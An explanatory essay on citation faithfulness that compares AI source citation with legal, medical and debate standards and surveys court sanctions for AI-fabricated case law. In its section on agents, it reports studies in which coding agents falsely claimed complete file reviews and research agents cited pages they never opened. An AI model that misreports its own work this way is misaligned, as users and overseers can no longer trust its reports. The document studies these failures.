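For claims with an unsupported addition, the team asked a model to search the guideline sections that the answering model had read and copy out the missing evidence. The verbatim check confirmed that the copied text appeared in those sections. The search succeeded for 316 of Opus 5's claims, raising the model's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. In most cases, the guideline supported what Opus 5 had written, but Opus 5 had quoted too little of it.

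If a quotation is too short to support a claim but the full guideline does support it, a reader can confirm the claim by opening the guideline. Reading further won't help if the guideline itself doesn't support the claim. Both cases count as failures in the study because a busy nurse may be unable to confirm either claim on the spot.

A court would normally punish only the second fault, making a claim that the opinion itself doesn't support. The Oregon notice's standard for a paraphrase is "what the case actually says", not the words the lawyer chose to quote. If a lawyer's quotation supports half her point and the next paragraph of the opinion supports the rest, her brief may be less persuasive, but she has not misstated the law. Rollo's account of *Perconti* failed because no part of the opinion supported it. A short quotation is itself a fault when the omitted text would change the reader's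 mind, as with the missing sentence in *Precision Specialty Metals*.

A debate judge would care more about the short quotation, because he decides the round on what the debaters present. If a card doesn't prove its headline, the opponent can say so and the argument may fail. Choosing a weak passage doesn't by itself break the evidence rules.

The 85.1% is therefore closer than the 37.1% to what a court would want to know, though it has problems too. The team confirmed that the recovered text was in the guideline, but no second judge confirmed that it completed the proof, so some recoveries may be wrong. On the other hand, the search covered only unsupported additions. Of the 98 Opus 5 claims that remained unsupported, 54 overstated the strength, scope or causal meaning of the quotation, and nobody searched for better evidence for those. Some may match a stronger statement elsewhere in the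 guideline. The rest are probably the study's clearest examples of claims that go further than the source.

The conditions were also favourable, as the team acknowledges. The questions came from the guidelines themselves, so the evidence was nearly always available. When the sources only partly answer a user's question, a model has more opportunity to add claims they don't support.

### Error rates in law and medicine

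The UNC Law Library cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools, from *Hallucination Free?* by Magesh and colleagues (2025). The paper counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claims. The rates therefore include claims like Rollo's about *Perconti*, but they don't show how common such claims are. Even a correct statement of the law counted as a hallucination if the cited case was about something else, which is sensible because lawyers have to give the court an authority as well as a correct conclusion.

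SourceCheckup, a 2025 project by Wu and colleagues, checked the web pages that models cited in answers to medical questions. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, half or more of the responses were not fully supported. Like the EBU's figure for quotations, this figure counts whole answers, so most individual claims could still be supported. If an answer makes ten claims and each has a 95% chance of being supported, the answer has about a 60% chance of being fully supported.

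Deep research agents also cite pages that don't support their claims. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) describes a study by Onweller and colleagues in which the agents' links usually worked and led to pages on the right topic, but the pages supported the agents' claims much less often. A reader who checked only that the links worked and the pages were relevant would miss the problem. Accuracy fell as the agents made more searches and other tool calls.

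People also cite sources for claims the sources don't support. In medical research, "quotation accuracy" means whether a reference supports the claim attached to it, even when the author quotes no words. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of medical publications and estimated that 16.9% of such claims were inaccurate and 8.0% had major errors. The same pair's 2015 review estimated 25.4% and 11.9%. The two reviews pooled different sets of studies, so the lower figures don't show that authors became more careful.

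These human rates are a better comparison for the 85.1% than for the 37.1%, because the reviewers checked claims against the cited publication, not a short extract from it. By that measure, Opus 5 left 14.9% of its claims unsupported, close to the 16.9% for medical authors. The comparison is rough because the medical authors chose their own sources from a whole literature, while Opus 5 received a few relevant pages, and because the 14.9% includes claims that only lacked a quotation. Still, the human figures make it unreasonable to treat every unsupported citation as peculiar to language models.

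### How far model judges agree with people

Most of these studies use a model to decide whether a source supports a claim, because checking thousands of claims by hand takes too long. To test their judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Zhang and colleagues had two team members label 70 claims without seeing the model's verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two people scored 0.853 with each other. The model scored 0.858 with one of them and 0.810 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

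Whenever the model and a human annotator disagreed, the model's rating was stricter. Of the 30 claims that the model rated partly supported, one annotator thought four were fully supported and the other thought five were. If Opus 5's partly supported claims followed the same pattern, its rate would rise from 37.1% to around 46%. The sample is too small for a firm correction, but it suggests that the published rates are somewhat low.

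The results changed more when the team repeated the whole evaluation with two other models as judges. GPT-5 mini agreed well with DeepSeek, with a kappa of 0.788, but Grok 4.3 was stricter than both, with a kappa of 0.647. DeepSeek judged 73.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims to be fully supported, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5 mini and 53.6% for Grok. But all three judges ranked the same four models highest, in the same order. Comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, at least when one judge has scored them all.

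Clinical guidelines are fairly easy to judge because they state doses, thresholds and patient groups explicitly, but judicial opinions are harder. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot legal citations that researchers had deliberately corrupted. The models caught nearly all the easy errors. The hardest errors apparently kept the right case but pointed to the wrong passage. The models caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of these in a set of court opinions, and 51.5% to 82.7% in a set of briefs. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on the hardest errors than two models from Anthropic's smaller Sonnet line.

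The models that caught more errors also raised more false alarms. GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the hardest errors in the court opinions, the best score of any model, but wrongly flagged 34.9% of the valid citations. In a brief with 50 citations, five of them with errors of this kind, it would flag about three of the bad citations and 16 of the good ones. A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would have to reread about 19 cases to find three errors, and would miss the other two.

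*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* concludes that automatic judges can help decide which claims to examine first, but that people should make the important decisions. The legal results support this conclusion better than some of the paper's own evidence does. The paper cites CiteME, a 2024 test in which models identified the right paper for a claim at most 18.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for people. But finding a source is a different task from judging whether a given source supports a claim, and the models tested are now old.

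## Citing a source that was not read or not used

A debater who quotes her source accurately and in context can still break Rule 7.2.C, the NSDA's rule against clipping, by misstating how much of it she read aloud. For example, she might highlight 200 words of an article, read only 150 of them, and tell the judge that she read everything highlighted.

A judge who reviewed the card later would credit her with 50 words that nobody heard, which is unfair to an opponent who used his speaking time to read his cards in full. The judge's decision on clipping is final, whereas tournament officials can hear appeals about distortion and non-existent evidence. This is probably because officials can compare a card with its source after the round, but they weren't there to hear the speech.

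The rule against clipping covers only what a debater reads aloud. A debater who reads every highlighted word of a card from a summer debate camp hasn't broken the rule, even if she has never seen the article the card quotes.

The legal counterpart is a certificate that a lawyer has read the cases she cites, like the one the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered in *Ringo*. It would be false if she had read only summaries, even if every case existed and supported her point. An ordinary signature under Rule 11 certifies less, because the rule doesn't explicitly require reading the cases, although a court would probably expect a reasonable inquiry to include opening them.

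### Agents that claim to have read every file

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied a close machine equivalent of clipping. They gave coding agents sets of files to review, such as mathematical proofs or a billing service's code, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files were short enough for every model to read at once. The team then compared each agent's final report with the log of its actions.

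In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not access at least one of the files. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The team calls both groups misleading, but only the first matches clipping, because a violation of the debate rule requires a false claim. The agent made such a claim in 35.9% of all runs. Claude Opus 5 had no runs in the second group, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 8 of 82 incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in 54.

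A debate judge would probably find more violations than the team did. A debater clips if she skips any highlighted text, whereas the team counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents that made false claims also missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

### Pages cited but never opened

Most readers will assume that the writer read a cited source, although the citation doesn't expressly say so. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked how often research agents had opened the pages they cited. The table gives the results for one set of 65 research questions.

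| System | Cited links opened |
|---|---|
| QUEST | 73.8% (217 of 294) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% (169 of 611) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% (95 of 496) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% (34 of 1,458) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% (12 of 1,277) |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% (5 of 1,082) |

These rates are not fully comparable. Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns, so the researchers couldn't see how much text the two Claude models received without opening a page. QUEST's high rate is also less impressive than it looks, because a separate model reads each page and passes on only selected extracts.

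The evidence is clearest for Luna. In 45 of its 65 reports, it opened none of the pages it cited. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. That is roughly 100 words, or about half the length of the underlined part of an average debate card.

To find out whether reading would have helped, the team gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the pages they had cited and had them write new reports with web search off. They then measured how many of the main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited evidence warranted:

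| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions to match conclusions to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| With the full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Providing the documents alone helped only a little. A model can still overstate a source when it has the full text, and telling it to be careful won't help it report a qualification it never saw.

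### Support without use

Even with the full text of a source, a model may answer from its training and then cite the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked about the capital of Germany and has two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, the citation is correct, but a reader can't tell from the output whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from training and then matched the document to it.

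Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees is doing what they call post-rationalization. A model can also use a source and still make a claim the source doesn't support, for example by changing "might" to "will".

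To look for post-rationalization, the team tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave the model questions that people had typed into a search engine, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it to the end of another passage that had no evidence for the claim, and asked the question again. Where they could match the phrase in the new answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it. It did in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had identified the passage as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else.

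The experiment by Wallat and colleagues doesn't establish that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalized, although *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites it for that claim and the researchers summarize their result similarly. The 57% comes from a single model, Command R+, which is now old, and from passages that the researchers had doctored to attract a citation. The passage that originally supported the claim was apparently still in the prompt, so the model may have taken its answer from there and added a second citation because the words matched. The results are better evidence that Command R+ often placed citations by matching words.

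van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar shortcut inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied either a document with the answer or an irrelevant one. By copying internal values from one run into the other, they could see which values switched the citation on or off. The values at the word "Uganda" in the question were enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer itself mattered less than the researchers had expected. The citation therefore seems to depend heavily on whether a name in the question also appears in the document, and the model can make that match separately from working out the answer. These were one-fact questions on a single document, so longer answers may work differently.

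### The removal test

Without looking inside a model, a researcher can test for source use by deleting the source from the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. A more sensitive version measures the probability that the model assigns to its original claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a source's score as a subtraction:

**score = probability of the claim with the source − probability of the claim without it**

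Take the three invented sources about a washing machine tariff from the discussion of citation recall. Source A reports that prices rose 12%, B reports on imports and C on jobs. Suppose a model has all three, writes that prices rose 12%, and cites A and B. The probabilities might be:

| Sources in the prompt | Probability of the claim | Score of the missing source |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | |
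| B and C | 0.05 | A: 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.89 | B: 0.01 |
| A and B | 0.90 | C: 0.00 |

The model evidently relied on A. The citation to B is decoration, because the claim is almost as likely without it.

Running the model once for every source gets expensive when the prompt is long. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper way:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
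2. Delete about half of the sentences at random and record the probability p of the original statement. Repeat this with different random deletions, 32 times in all.
3. Convert each p to log(p/(1−p)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to predict with a simple sum.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts this number from which sentences were present, using a method that gives most sentences a weight of zero.

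Each sentence's weight is its score. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the prompt had 98 sentences, and 32 trials were enough to identify the two mainly responsible for the answer. So few were enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the size of that handful, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In tests on two small models, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, such as choosing the sentences most similar to the answer.

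ContextCite needs access to the model's probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that doesn't. It removes one document at a time, has the model answer again, and compares the two texts:

**score = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations**

Each change runs from 0, if the two versions are the same, to 1, if they have nothing in common. ProvenAI then labels each document by comparing its score with a threshold, which is normally the median score for that question:

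| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Hallucinated citation" is a confusing label, because the document exists and may fully support the answer.

In the worked example, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model had ten documents, answered correctly that both were American, and cited the right two. ProvenAI labeled one of the cited documents as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. It also labeled seven uncited documents as influential.

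Faizan and Alharthi suggest that the uncited documents, some of them about other American filmmakers, may have reinforced the answer. But the scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so even the "hallucinated" citation must have scored about 0.7 or more. This suggests instead that removing almost any document made this small model write a substantially different text, and the score doesn't distinguish a new answer from new wording. The researchers also switched off the removal test when they ran the system on all 7,405 questions, so they have no overall rate of unused citations.

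Documents that influence an answer without being cited are still worth studying. Amani and colleagues found that, depending on the chatbot, 14% to 53% of the claims in answers were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Some of those claims may have come from the uncited pages. Others may have come from the chatbot's memory, since the team measured whether a page supported a claim, not whether the chatbot used it.

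### Duplicate sources and familiar facts

The removal test can miss a source that the model used. Suppose the prompt also contains source D, a newspaper article that repeats the 12% figure. If a researcher removes only A, the model can still take the figure from D, and the probability might stay at 0.89. The same happens if she removes only D. Both sources score close to zero, although the probability would fall sharply if she removed both.

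ContextCite handles this better because its random deletions sometimes remove every copy. With two copies, this happens in about a quarter of trials, and each copy gets roughly half the weight it would have had alone. With five copies, it happens in only about one trial in 32, and each gets roughly a sixteenth of the weight it would have had alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when many sources contain the same information.

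*The Deterministic Horizon* argues that trust depends on whether the output would change if a cited document were unavailable. The problem with this standard is that a claim established by two good sources would deserve less trust than a claim that rests on one, because either of the two could be removed without changing the output.

Facts that the model already knew cause a similar problem. A model asked for the capital of Germany will almost certainly answer "Berlin" with or without a document about Germany, so the document scores close to zero. The low score shows that the model didn't need the document, but the model may still have used it.

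The test can also miss indirect use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from a source, but the model can work out the age from the first sentence, so removing the source may barely affect the second.

### Changing the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid some of these problems by changing a fact in the source instead of removing it. They choose a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, it answered from memory. Duplicate sources aren't a problem, because every copy has the same false number.

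In one example, the researchers changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* in the passages from 1977 to 1952. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967. The model repeated this wrong date, and its citation reflected what it had used.

Across six small models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the researchers could classify came from memory. The four models that cited regularly attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages. The share of claims classified as coming from memory was roughly twice as high before the researchers noticed that they had left true dates in passage titles, where a model could still read them.

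The results also show that a model can know a fact without relying on that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of these. A removal test would probably have given the passages low scores for many of those claims.

But a model that rejects a false date may be using good judgment. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 16.3% of the time when the researchers moved dates by more than a century, compared with 4.6% when the change was only two to five years. The test measures how a model answers when its memory and its sources conflict. In ordinary use they usually agree, and both may contribute to the answer.

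Abbas and colleagues also argue that checking for support can't detect this fault, and report that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at separating the two kinds of claim. The argument is right for ordinary sources, since a source that supports a claim will pass the check whether or not the model used it. But their experiment is weak evidence for the argument. The altered passages contradicted the claims the model made from memory, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch, for example between 1952 in the passage and 1977 in the claim.

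### Does use matter if the source supports the claim?

People often cite sources for things they already knew. A lawyer may know a filing rule from years of practice and look up a case only because the court expects one. If the case states the rule, she hasn't misled anyone, and her brief would pass all three checks in the Oregon notice. On this view, a citation is there to let readers confirm the claim, so it doesn't matter how the writer arrived at it.

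van Dort and Heuss object that readers in technical fields often can't judge a source for themselves. A patient who asks about a drug interaction may trust the answer because it appears to come from the cited document. But if the document does support the answer, her trust in that answer is justified. The objection is really a reason to check support carefully on her behalf.

A guideline that states a dose is equally good evidence however the writer found it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a passage can't confirm a claim that wasn't drawn from it. A better objection is that a writer who starts with the conclusion can pick whichever source agrees, which matters when sources disagree. If five studies find that a tariff raised prices and one finds that it didn't, a model that starts with the minority view can cite the one study, and a check of that citation alone will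 find full support.

Whether a model uses its source also matters when the source changes. Suppose a hospital gives an assistant its dosing guideline, and the assistant answers from memory. The guideline will support the assistant's answers as long as it matches what the model learned in training. When the hospital revises a dose, the assistant may give the old one and cite the new guideline. A support check would catch that mistake, but checks run before the revision would have found nothing wrong. Changing a dose in a test copy of the guideline could have revealed the problem earlier.

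If a reader has checked a single citation, it is probably enough that the source supports the claim. Someone choosing a system to work with changing or conflicting documents has more reason to ask whether it uses the sources it cites. Source use also matters when an assistant says that its answer is based on the attached files. That is a claim about what the assistant did, like the debater's claim to have read every highlighted word, and it can be false even if the files support everything in the answer.

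## Fault, seriousness and penalty

A brief in an immigration appeal quoted *Kamalthas v. INS* for the statement that a finding against an applicant's credibility is "not necessarily a death knell" to protection under the Convention Against Torture. Those words appear in a different decision, not in *Kamalthas*, although *Kamalthas* broadly supports the same point.

Anyone judging this error has to decide whether it was a misrepresentation, whether it was material, and whether anyone was at fault. It was a misrepresentation, because the brief attributed words to a source that doesn't contain them. It probably wasn't material, since a judge who trusted the quotation would still have had a roughly correct idea of the law. Fault depends on how the error got there. If a lawyer moved some sentences around and left a citation behind, that is ordinary carelessness. Filing a draft without ever opening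 *Kamalthas* is worse, because by signing it the lawyer vouches for a check that nobody made.

The quotation comes from the briefs in the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026). The judges found a violation and said it made no difference that the quoted words appeared in a case other than the one cited. They did not decide how they would have treated a plausible explanation that a citation had been misplaced, because the lawyer didn't offer one for the quotations.

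### What debate judges and courts ask

A debate judge mostly decides whether a misrepresentation occurred. The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) defines its violations largely by comparing a card with its source, or with what the debater read aloud. Materiality matters only for distortion, when a debater has deleted words or added them in brackets. Fault hardly matters. Debaters must use evidence in good faith, but no penalty depends on whether they did. If a summer camp deleted a "not" from a card, a student who innocently reads it faces the same penalty as one who deleted the word herself.

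*District-Specific Reminders* gives the penalties:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Distortion or non-existent evidence | Loss of the round and disqualification from the tournament |
| Clipping, straw argument or ellipses | Loss of the round, normally with zero speaker points |
| Faulty spoken or written citation, unclear marking, private letters | Whatever the judge thinks fit, from nothing to the loss of the round |

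These penalties don't closely match how serious the offenses are. A debater who adds a harmless "new" without brackets commits distortion and faces disqualification. If she attributes to the author a view the author rejects, she only loses the round, although she has misled the judge far more. Clipping also carries the lighter penalty, even though the debater misrepresents what she herself has just done.

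The association's national office can go further "depending on the severity", by notifying the student's school, taking away merit points or revoking membership. This is the only stage where the rules clearly leave room to consider fault. A debater who makes a formal allegation and fails to prove it loses the round.

Judges in court ask about fault much more often, and they recognize degrees of it. The lowest is failure to inquire, which means signing a filing without reasonably checking it. That can be enough for a sanction, as the reprimand in *Precision Specialty Metals* showed. Recklessness means going ahead despite an obvious risk that the filing is wrong. Bad faith involves knowing that something is false, or deliberately avoiding finding out. Charlotin's database entry for *Mata v. Avianca* quotes Judge Castel's finding of bad faith, which rested on "acts of conscious avoidance and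 false and misleading statements to the Court".

Lawyers rarely admit to bad faith, so judges infer it. In *Lnu*, a lawyer said that "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742" was a typographical error for *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198. The judges could not see how a typing error would change the name, the volume and the page, and concluded that he knew his explanation was false.

Arguing that a fake citation was immaterial is a weak defense in court. The lawyers in *Lnu* argued that their fake citations supported points that were not decisive or "hotly contested". The judges replied that every claim in a brief, however minor, needs real authority.

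Whether AI caused the error also makes little difference. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the judges in *Whiting v. City of Athens* fined two lawyers $15,000 each without expressly finding that they had used AI. They also ordered the lawyers to pay double costs and the other side's full legal fees for the appeal. The *Lnu* judges explained that lawyers break the rules by signing and filing, "not … at the point of research and drafting".

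### *Ringo v. Colquhoun*

In December 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals set a monetary penalty for each error in a lawyer's brief. Charles Ringo was representing himself in an appeal in his lawsuit against a design studio. The studio's lawyer filed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases and attributed a fabricated statement of law to a real one. The court struck the brief on its own initiative and ordered an explanation. The lawyer apologized but did not clearly explain how the errors had happened.

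Chief Judge Lagesen (2025), in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, fined the lawyer $500 per false citation, and $1,000 for every quotation or statement of law that was false:

**(2 × $500) + (1 × $1,000) = $2,000**

She chose these amounts after looking at other courts' penalties, which ranged from $1,000 in Illinois and Utah to $10,000 in California. She said they were reasonable at least for what seemed to be a lawyer's first offence.

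Lagesen did not explain why a false quotation costs twice as much as a fake case. This could be because a fake case is easier to catch than a false quotation from a real one. But the schedule can also seem too lenient on fake cases. A lawyer who cites an invented case usually says what it decided, and Lagesen apparently didn't charge extra for that, so misdescribing a real case costs more than inventing both a case and its holding.

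She gave three reasons for calling the situation "exceptionally grave". The lawyer had breached professional duties. The court had to spend hours on law that doesn't exist, which took time from people whose lawyers had cited real cases. And courts treat similar people alike by following earlier decisions, so invented decisions threaten the rule of law.

Lagesen also refused to call the errors hallucinations. She quoted a dictionary to show that the word usually means perceiving things that aren't there because of a disorder or a drug. AI software perceives nothing and has no disorder, and it produces nonexistent law "in accordance with its design". In her view, the word obscures both what is happening and how serious it is. If false citations are a normal product of the software, a lawyer who files them can't blame a freak malfunction.

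The studio could file a new brief within 28 days. If it kept the same lawyer, he had to certify that

1. he had drafted the brief himself, without using generative AI to produce a draft;
2. he had read every case and other source of law it cited;
3. he had verified that every source it cited, quoted or paraphrased exists.

He could still use the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis for research, and an ordinary spelling checker. The third item covers only whether the sources exist. A lawyer could truthfully certify all three and still misquote a case he had read, although reading it should have given him a good chance of noticing the error.

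### The schedule in later cases

The same court applied the schedule in March 2026 to William Ghiorso, a lawyer in Salem, whose brief had at least 15 fake citations and nine fake quotations. The opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces at length, gives the calculation:

**(15 × $500) + (9 × $1,000) = $16,500**

The total would have been higher if the judges had also counted the real cases that the brief misdescribed. They did not count them because they had already decided to cap the penalty at $10,000. They gave three reasons for the cap: Ghiorso had answered their order before *Ringo* came out, explained in detail how the errors arose, and reported new checking procedures at his office. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* connects the lower fine with his serious health problems. The judges mentioned those problems but did not list them among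 their reasons for the cap.

Ghiorso's delay counted against him. The opposing lawyer had emailed him about the citations in April 2025 and mentioned them again in a footnote to her side's brief. He did nothing for seven months, until the judges asked him about the citations in person. He told the judges that his staff had copied them from a page they found through a search engine, and that Google's AI answers would still present many of the fake cases as real.

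The schedule isn't mandatory. In *Williams v. Honl*, decided that April, the opening brief cited nine cases and, for six of them, gave quotations that don't exist or legal claims that the cases couldn't plausibly support. At $1,000 per error, the penalty would have been at least $6,000. Lagesen instead ordered the lawyers to reimburse their opponent for $8,044.25 in legal fees, mostly for answering a brief that the court had thrown out. The amount of such an award depends on how much work the errors caused, so a single false quotation that the other side spends a week searching for could cost the lawyers more than ten fake cases that a clerk rules out in an hour.

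She declined to dismiss the appeal, because nothing suggested that the client had played any part in using the fabricated law.

### What makes a penalty worse

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, shows how severe a penalty can be. According to *Parade of Horribles*, an article from the Washington State Bar Association (WSBA), the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months containing a total of 15 fake cases and eight fake quotations. When the fakes came to light, the lawyers gave no explanation but offered to file a correction if the other side pressed for sanctions. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that they also deleted fake cases but left the statements of law those cases had supported. The judge called this a coverup. Vice Chancellor Will later objected to a very similar edit in *Leiske v. Kidd*, where the lawyer had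 deleted only the quotation marks.

The federal judge, Mark Clarke, borrowed the *Ringo* schedule and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. He also struck the briefs, awarded the defendants their legal fees and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently. Dismissal punishes the client, but there was evidence that one plaintiff had helped produce the fake material. Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", as quoted in the ABA Journal.

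In March 2026, Clarke ordered the plaintiffs' local lawyer to pay 15% of the $94,704.38 in fees and costs, or about $14,200, for failing to take a meaningful part in the case (Mealey's, *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees*, 2026). The lawyer had to pay even though he had let someone else write the brief.

The same federal court had recently imposed no sanctions in a much milder case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*. A firm's brief contained two AI-generated fake citations, but the firm promptly admitted the problem and took steps to correct it. Because the other case involved 23 fakes, the comparison can't show how much of the difference in outcome was due to candor.

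*Lnu v. Blanche* is better evidence. Mike Singh Sethi's law firm had unlicensed law graduates write its immigration briefs, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. Sethi's opening brief cited two fake cases and included two quotations that weren't in the opinions he named. When the firm noticed the fake cases, Sethi called them typographical errors and asked the court to replace them with two real cases with similar names. The real cases did not support his points.

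His colleague William Rounds then argued the appeal. He told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, but conceded a few minutes later that it was "possible" that someone had. The judges thought he could not have known for certain either way, and wrote that candor "requires admissions of uncertainty".

The judges fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended both from practising before the court for six months. Only Sethi had violated the rules on filing, because only his name was on the briefs. Rounds received the same penalty for what he said afterwards. The judges attributed the severity of the discipline to the lawyers' "repeated failure of candor", and wrote that it might have been lighter if the first correction had included an admission and an apology.

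In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer did admit it. Steven Howe was representing a poor defendant at public expense. His brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is an AI product sold by Westlaw. All his authorities were real, but three quotations were invented. He also wrote that one decision had reversed a longer sentence, when the court had upheld that sentence. He said another was decided on a lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded that he did.

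Howe told the judges how he had used the software and accepted full responsibility. They noted his candor and his 40 years without discipline. They did not fine or suspend him, but they refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him as the defendant's lawyer and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. His admission could not undo the delay to his client's appeal, and the judges thought public funding made the harm worse.

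Under the *Ringo* schedule, Howe's three quotations and two misdescribed decisions would have cost $5,000, counting each error once. The errors the judges identified in the two *Lnu* briefs would have cost about $6,000. Penalties based only on the number and kind of errors would therefore have been similar. The actual results differed more, mainly because of what the lawyers did after somebody noticed the errors, though Sethi had also filed fake cases in two other appeals.

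In *Fletcher*, too, the judges said they would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Courts have a practical reason to punish concealment heavily. They depend on lawyers to point out errors, and a lawyer who conceals one leaves the judge and the opponent to find it.

### Charlotin's counts

Damien Charlotin's database is the usual source for how often hallucinations appear in legal filings. Its total was 1,455 in mid-May 2026 and 2,184 on October 10. By November 23 it was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

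Vaquill AI downloaded the data in October and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these, and lawyers for 587. There were four lawyers' entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by the time of the download. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000, and the sums include awards of legal fees as well as fines. In most of the lawyers' entries, nobody had identified the AI tool.

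The database's growth does not show that AI-assisted filings became less reliable, because nobody knows how many of them there were. If lawyers used AI ten times as much and made errors half as often, the database would still grow fivefold. An error is also recorded only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it. A brief with one bad citation and a brief with 30 each count as a single case. Charlotin warns that he doesn't track every fake citation, and he includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) also combines suspected and confirmed cases in its count of 100 British cases.

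The same problem applies to the recent decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin, who thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", mostly credits better AI models for the decline. He may be right, but delay in finding decisions probably explains some of it. By Robert's figures, courts had issued 1,406 of the listed decisions by the end of March. In mid-May, halfway through a quarter that now has 435, the database held only 1,455. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, many of that spring's cases must have been added later, and the autumn's figures are likely to rise in the same way.

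Fewer cases could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot. The *Lnu* judges expected misdescriptions of real cases to go unnoticed more often than fake cases.

### Scoring two answers by severity

The *Ringo* schedule can also be used to score models. Suppose two models answer the same legal question with ten citations each, and a lawyer checks them all:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
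| Fake cases | 4 | 1 |
| False quotations from real cases | 0 | 1 |
| Real cases cited for law they don't contain | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of errors** | **4** | **3** |
| ***Ringo* score** | **$2,000** | **$2,500** |

B has fewer errors, but A ranks higher under the *Ringo* weights. The weighted ranking is more useful for a reader who looks up every case. She will find all four of A's fakes in a few minutes and still have six good citations. She will also find B's fake, but she will miss its other two errors unless she reads the opinions. A reader who checks nothing may be worse off with A, because four of its points have no authority.

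The ranking is also easy to change. In the Ghiorso order, the judges charged for fake quotations even when the case was fake too. If each of A's fake cases came with a quotation, A's score would therefore rise to $6,000, though a researcher counting faulty citations would still find four.

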